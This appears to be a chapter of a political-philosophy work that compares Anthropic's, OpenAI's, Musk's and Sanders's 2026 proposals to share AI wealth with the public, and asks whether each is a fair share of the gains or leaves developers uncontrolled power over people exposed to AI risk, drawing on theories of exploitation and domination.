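During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk each offered the public some of the wealth from AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. No laboratory has offered to give away everything it gained by exposing people to risk, but the three offers are the closest real cases to the opening example, in which a company controls the risk and shares the gains.

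Before AI companies had such wealth to share, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, proposed that they commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits, since the promise costs little while such profits are still unlikely.

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October, a month before its shares began trading. It planned to put 5 per cent of its shares into a wholly owned limited liability company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion at listing, which would make those shares worth about $75 billion. The fund might donate to charities, pay particular groups directly or help workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political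 donations. Its founders had also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to donate. Together with the fund's 5 per cent, these pledges cover roughly 20 per cent of the company.

Anthropic chose the 5 per cent itself, subject to its stockholders' approval, as Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above some baseline, but is not required to. Anthropic's description of the fund as having "a structure that increases the stake as the company grows" makes the increase sound automatic. When it announced the fund, Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, and it said it would explain in the following months how the fund would be governed.

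Since Anthropic will own the fund, who controls Anthropic matters more than the fund's rules. The right to profit from Anthropic is already separate from the right to direct it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are separate from the board and choose new trustees themselves, elects the other four. Amazon owns about 14.6 per cent of the stock, nearly three times what the fund would get, but has no vote on general matters.

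The trust is a check on the founders because it can replace most of the board, and the board can stop a release. But the people exposed to Anthropic's systems don't choose the trustees. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company's aim of balancing its stockholders' interests with, among other things, "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to strike this kind of balance. Under Delaware's corporation law, though, only stockholders can sue to enforce that requirement, and in a listed company of Anthropic's size they must together hold at least $2 million of stock. A patient whose records an Anthropic agent opened would have to rely on such stockholders to enforce it.

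### Altman's 5 per cent and Musk's two shares

In April, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). By July, Sam Altman had suggested in early talks with the Trump administration that each leading American developer give the government 5 per cent of its stock, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. It was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree.

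The government would presumably have decided who benefited, and officials already disagreed about it. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* summarises a Semafor report that the Treasury Secretary wanted to put AI stock into children's savings accounts, while the Commerce Secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's. Avcioglu presents Altman's offer as an attempt to ease political pressure on OpenAI. A shareholder with 5 per cent can't normally block company decisions, and it has a reason to want the share price to rise.

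Musk answered Anthropic's announcement by recommending that it give the shares "directly to the public", and the next day he pledged one of his SpaceX shares to every child in America. On 25 November, SpaceX, which owns xAI, said it would put one newly issued share into every active Trump Account (a tax-advantaged savings account the US government set up for children), and that Musk would match it. In *Elon Musk doubles pledge*, Vercoe (2026) values two shares for each of 72 million children at about $18.4 billion, or roughly $255 a child.

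Some children may not get the donated SpaceX shares. It was unclear how many Trump accounts were active, and Khan notes in *‘Every Child In America’* that SpaceX hadn't explained how children without one would receive anything. The company's shares were due in December and Musk's after mid-June 2027. Families can't choose, refuse or sell the donated stock for five years, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*.

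The children would also have almost no influence over the company. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Share To Every Child In America Next Year* reports that Musk holds about 4.8 billion shares, or 48.4 per cent of SpaceX, and about 85 per cent of the votes. On those figures, the children's 144 million shares would be about 1.4 per cent of the company and probably carry less than half of one per cent of the votes.

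### Sanders's half

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A 5 per cent annual payout from $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

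Sanders's bill is the only one of the four proposals that would give the public a say over risk as well as money. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the bill summary quoted by AP. Before Sanders introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also get equal representation on each company's board. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes a statement in which Sanders said of AI, "The American people must have the ability to slow it down."

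Taking half the stock wouldn't by itself give a public fund control of Anthropic. All the company's ordinary voting shares carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so a fund with half of them would have about 25 per cent and couldn't elect any directors if the founders disagreed. To give the fund control, the law would have to override the company's charter. The bill has virtually no chance of passing Congress, according to TAG24, which adds that critics point out that Norway's fund, which Sanders admires, limits its stake in any company to 10 per cent.

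| Offer | Size | Who chose the size | Who can change it | Who picks the beneficiaries | The public's say over risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of its shares, about $75 billion | Anthropic | Its board decides on any increase | Anthropic, under rules it promised to publish | None |
| Altman's plan | 5% of each leading American developer, about $42.6 billion from OpenAI | OpenAI, as an opening proposal | The companies and the government | The government | Very little |
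| Shares for children | Two SpaceX shares each, about $18.4 billion | Musk and SpaceX | Musk and SpaceX, until they transfer the shares | Musk and SpaceX | Probably under 0.5% of SpaceX's votes |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of the stock, about $7 trillion | Sanders, then Congress | Congress | Congress | A commission with voting shares |

### Is 5 per cent a fair share?

A fair-share theorist first has to ask whether an offer covers the expected loss. Häggström's one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or a loss of $80 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. Anthropic's fund would be worth about $75 billion, or just over $9 for each person alive. That would almost cover the expected loss, but it would leave the people exposed to the risk with none of the surplus.

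If the risk were one in a thousand, the loss would be $80 trillion, more than 50 times Anthropic's expected value, so no share of the company could cover it. These sums are crude, because they treat human extinction as a large number of industrial accidents and leave out the other ways people gain from AI. A cheap cancer drug would be worth more than $9 to a patient, and a fair-share theorist should count it. But it is hard to see how Anthropic or Altman could have arrived at 5 per cent by estimating what the public was owed, because that estimate depends on a probability that experts put anywhere from negligible to alarmingly high.

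The offers also go to the wrong people, if the aim is to pay those who bear the risk. Musk's shares would go to American children and Sanders's dividend to Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people exposed to a global catastrophe. Anthropic's fund could pay people anywhere, which is an advantage over the other three. But Anthropic has committed only to exploring payments to "specific populations", which it hasn't named.

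### Twelve hours for B and two for A

Even a good dividend might not remove every complaint about exploitation. In Vrousalis's cases Two Plots and Basic Income, B has a decent income and gains from her deal with A, but she works twelve hours while A works two, and A takes most of the product. Vrousalis thinks A exploits her.

Suppose the fourteen hours produce 14 sacks of grain, one for each hour, and A takes 10 of them. A gives two hours of labour and receives ten hours' worth, while B gives twelve and receives four hours' worth, so eight hours pass from her to A. If she would have grown only 3 sacks in twelve hours on her own poor land, the deal still leaves her one sack better off.

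This is good evidence that exploitation doesn't require poverty. It is weaker evidence that exploitation is domination, because a fair-share theorist can also say that A's 10 sacks are too many. B's income even causes trouble for Vrousalis, because his conditions for relational vulnerability require B to lack something she needs to flourish. He could say that she needs access to good land, which A controls. But if she can live decently without farming and takes the job to buy a boat, A has much less power over her than the passer-by had over the woman in the pit.

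Counting labour hours doesn't show that people are exploited when they receive a dividend from a company they do no work for. A child with two SpaceX shares has given no labour and received the equivalent of about three and a half hours of it, at the $70 an hour that Vrousalis uses. By his measure of unequal exchange, she gains. If some of SpaceX's profits come from exploiting other people, she benefits slightly from that exploitation. She may also live in Southaven, where a family with two children would get shares worth about $510. That is roughly one month of the mortgage that Taylor Logsdon pays near xAI's turbines, and the family couldn't sell the shares for five years.

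B can gain from the deal and live decently but still have a complaint about the terms, and this point does carry over to the people exposed to AI. To apply it, a critic has to replace the eight hours with whatever a developer gains because those people have no control over the risk. Nobody can measure that gain as precisely as sacks of grain.

A dividend also gives people less independence than a basic income paid out of general taxes. With a basic income, B can refuse A's terms because her income doesn't depend on him. If voters in Sanders's system ordered the laboratories to slow down, the fund would probably fall in value and everyone's cheque would shrink. Sanders says the public can't lose money, since it would have paid nothing for the stock, but people who were used to receiving a thousand dollars a year would still feel a smaller cheque as a loss.

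### Four accounts, four situations

The four main theorists' verdicts are easier to compare if we separate the public's share of AI wealth from developers' power over the people they expose to risk. In the table, that power is controlled if those people, or someone answerable to them, can check it. A share is fair if it satisfies the correct theory of fair division, whichever that is.

| | Fair share | Unfair share |
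| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled power | Wertheimer: no exploitation. Vrousalis: none. Goodin: none. Young: none, unless the same groups always carry the burden. | Wertheimer: exploitation. Vrousalis: none. Goodin: none, if the public understands the deal. Young: exploitation, if the gains keep flowing from one group to another. |
| Uncontrolled power | Wertheimer: no exploitation. Vrousalis: domination, and exploitation only if the developer still profits from it. Goodin: neglect, if it pays people when it should protect them. Young: powerlessness. | Wertheimer: exploitation. Vrousalis: exploitation, if the gain comes from the power. Goodin: exploitation, if the developer takes advantage of their dependence. Young: powerlessness, and exploitation if the transfer is regular. |

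Wertheimer's verdict depends only on the column, because his test is about the price. Vrousalis's verdict depends mostly on the row, because he would say that a developer with no power over the public can't dominate the public and so can't exploit it, however little the developer pays.

Goodin's verdict depends partly on whether anyone outside a developer can stop it. If someone can, the developer no longer has discretion over other people's safety, and their dependence isn't exploitable. If nobody can, the developer has to protect them, and paying people for a danger doesn't protect them from it. A developer that sends generous cheques but won't spend a little on precautions has failed in its duty, but it exploits people only if it also uses their dependence to its own advantage.

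Young would ask which groups bear the risk, and whether the process that exposes them to it continues after the payment. In her example of a Massachusetts town, paying the residents would not have given them the power to refuse the hazardous waste plant.

Musk's shares belong in the bottom right of the table, because they are small compared with the gains, he chose the terms and he keeps control. Anthropic's fund is also in the bottom row, because nobody exposed to its systems can overrule its board. Its column is less certain. If the risk is tiny and the benefits of AI to everyone are large, the founders' and employees' pledges could bring the total close to a fair share. The right-hand column is a better guess for now, because the fund hardly covers a one-in-a-million risk and may spend its money on good causes unrelated to the people exposed. Altman's plan belongs in the bottom row too,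 because the American government can restrain OpenAI by passing laws without owning any shares.

Sanders's bill would move Americans into the top left if the commission did its job. It might not, because it would lose money on its $7 trillion of AI stock whenever it slowed the companies down, and a president who opposed slowing them could nominate commissioners who agreed. The bill would leave a herder in Kenya in the bottom right, with an American commission instead of an American company deciding on the risk.

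Nobody has made an offer in the top right. Arizona's driverless car law came closest. An elected legislature passed it almost unanimously, and it paid residents nothing for the risk.

### What the fair-share theorist can say about power

A fair-share theorist may think that everyone in this dispute has mistaken a cause of the wrong for the wrong itself. We worry when a harbour has only one tug because its master will probably overcharge. If he charges a fair price, few people mind that he has no competitors. On this view, power over people exposed to risk matters only because it usually leads to an unfair division of the gains, and the sensible response is to fix the division.

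This view can also account for the risk that a generous company will change its mind. Suppose a developer promises you $1,000 a year, but each year there is a 1 in 5 chance that it won't pay. The promise is worth $800 a year on average. If the developer offered $1,250 instead, the average would be $1,000, and on this view you would have no complaint about the uncertainty.

Republicans will answer by applying the same calculation to the kind master. Suppose his slave gets a good wage, plus a premium for the risk that the master will turn cruel. The man is still a slave, and a higher premium would not make him any freer. The fair-share theorist can agree that slavery is a terrible wrong and still deny that this well-paid slave is *exploited*. That seems a good defence of the theory as an account of the word "exploitation", but it means giving up the claim that power matters only because of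 how it divides the gains.

A second reply is that a large enough share would make people independent. This is true for workers. If the people who label violent text in Nairobi had a decent income from elsewhere, they could turn the job down or ask for much higher pay, and the company would lose most of its power over them. It is partly true for people who live near a data centre. Logsdon could move if she had the money, although her neighbours might not want to leave. A share doesn't help with a global catastrophe, because there would be nowhere to move to.

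Shares can give people control over a catastrophic risk only if the shares carry votes and a single holder has enough of them. Seventy-two million children with two shares each can't act together, and Musk would outvote them if they did. A commission that controlled half of a company could stop a release, but the protection would come from its votes, even if the shares paid no dividend. This reply works for catastrophic risk only by treating control as part of the fair share, which is close to what the domination theorists wanted.

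The third reply is that a generous developer isn't exploiting anyone. The power theorist should concede much of this. If a developer gives the people it exposes to risk everything it gained from their lack of control, it still dominates them, but Vrousalis's general definition of exploitation no longer applies. But the word "generous" is a problem for both sides. If those people had a right to be left alone, paying them settles a debt. A fair-share theorist has as much reason as anyone to object when a company calls a payment a gift, chooses the amount and decides who gets it.

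A gift to the public can also benefit the company that makes it. In the previous section's example, a laboratory gained 80 because voters couldn't insist on precautions and a delay. Suppose it gives the public 40, and the public is pleased enough to drop the demand for a law. The laboratory is still 40 ahead, and it has kept its power. There is no evidence yet that any of the 2026 offers has had this effect, but the possibility is a reason to be wary of share offers from companies under threat of regulation. Anthropic's promise not to use the fund for lobbying is a sensible precaution, although the company itself can still lobby. KSL's *Musk pledges go give a share of his SpaceX company* reports that Musk, who controls SpaceX and is its chief executive, gave more than $276 million to help Republicans in the midterm elections. He will therefore have a great deal of influence over the people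 who write SpaceX's rules even when children own a little of the company.

### A public that agrees to a poor return

Power theorists also face an awkward case. Suppose a country holds a fair vote on whether to allow the release that gains the developer 300 and imposes an expected loss of 100 on the public. Voters have seen the developer's own risk estimates, are under no pressure, and can refuse. They approve the release for a payment of 110, which leaves them 10 better off and the developer with 190. Since nobody has dominated the voters, Vrousalis's account implies that nobody has exploited them, even though the developer took 95 per cent of the surplus.

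This is less of a problem than it looks. Most people would sooner call the voters foolish, or bad at bargaining, than call them victims. Valdman would agree with Vrousalis, because the voters could reasonably have refused. Ferguson would say they had consented. Even Wertheimer might accept the price, because if many countries wanted the developer's payment, competition would push it down towards 100, and 110 would be slightly more than the market rate. Only someone who insists on something like an equal split has to call the deal exploitation.

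The case is harder if the voters are poor. A region that badly needs jobs might approve a dangerous data centre in return for very little, in a vote that breaks no rules. The power theorist may say that the voters' control isn't real, because the region needs something that the developer can withhold. But every public wants something from AI developers, such as medicine, economic growth or a lead over China. If any such need invalidates a public's permission, no public could ever give valid permission, and if none does, the poor region's vote counts too. The power theorist must therefore say how much need is too much, but has no threshold, just as Ferguson left open how much consent is enough.

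A fair vote would also bind only the people who had a part in it. The voters could accept 110 for themselves, but not a risk of extinction for a neighbouring country that had no vote and got none of the money.

None of the 2026 offers let the people exposed to the risk vote on whether to accept it. KSL reports that in an Associated Press-NORC poll that autumn, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. People who believe AI is moving too fast can still be willing to accept the risk for a good enough return, but nobody had asked them what return they would require.
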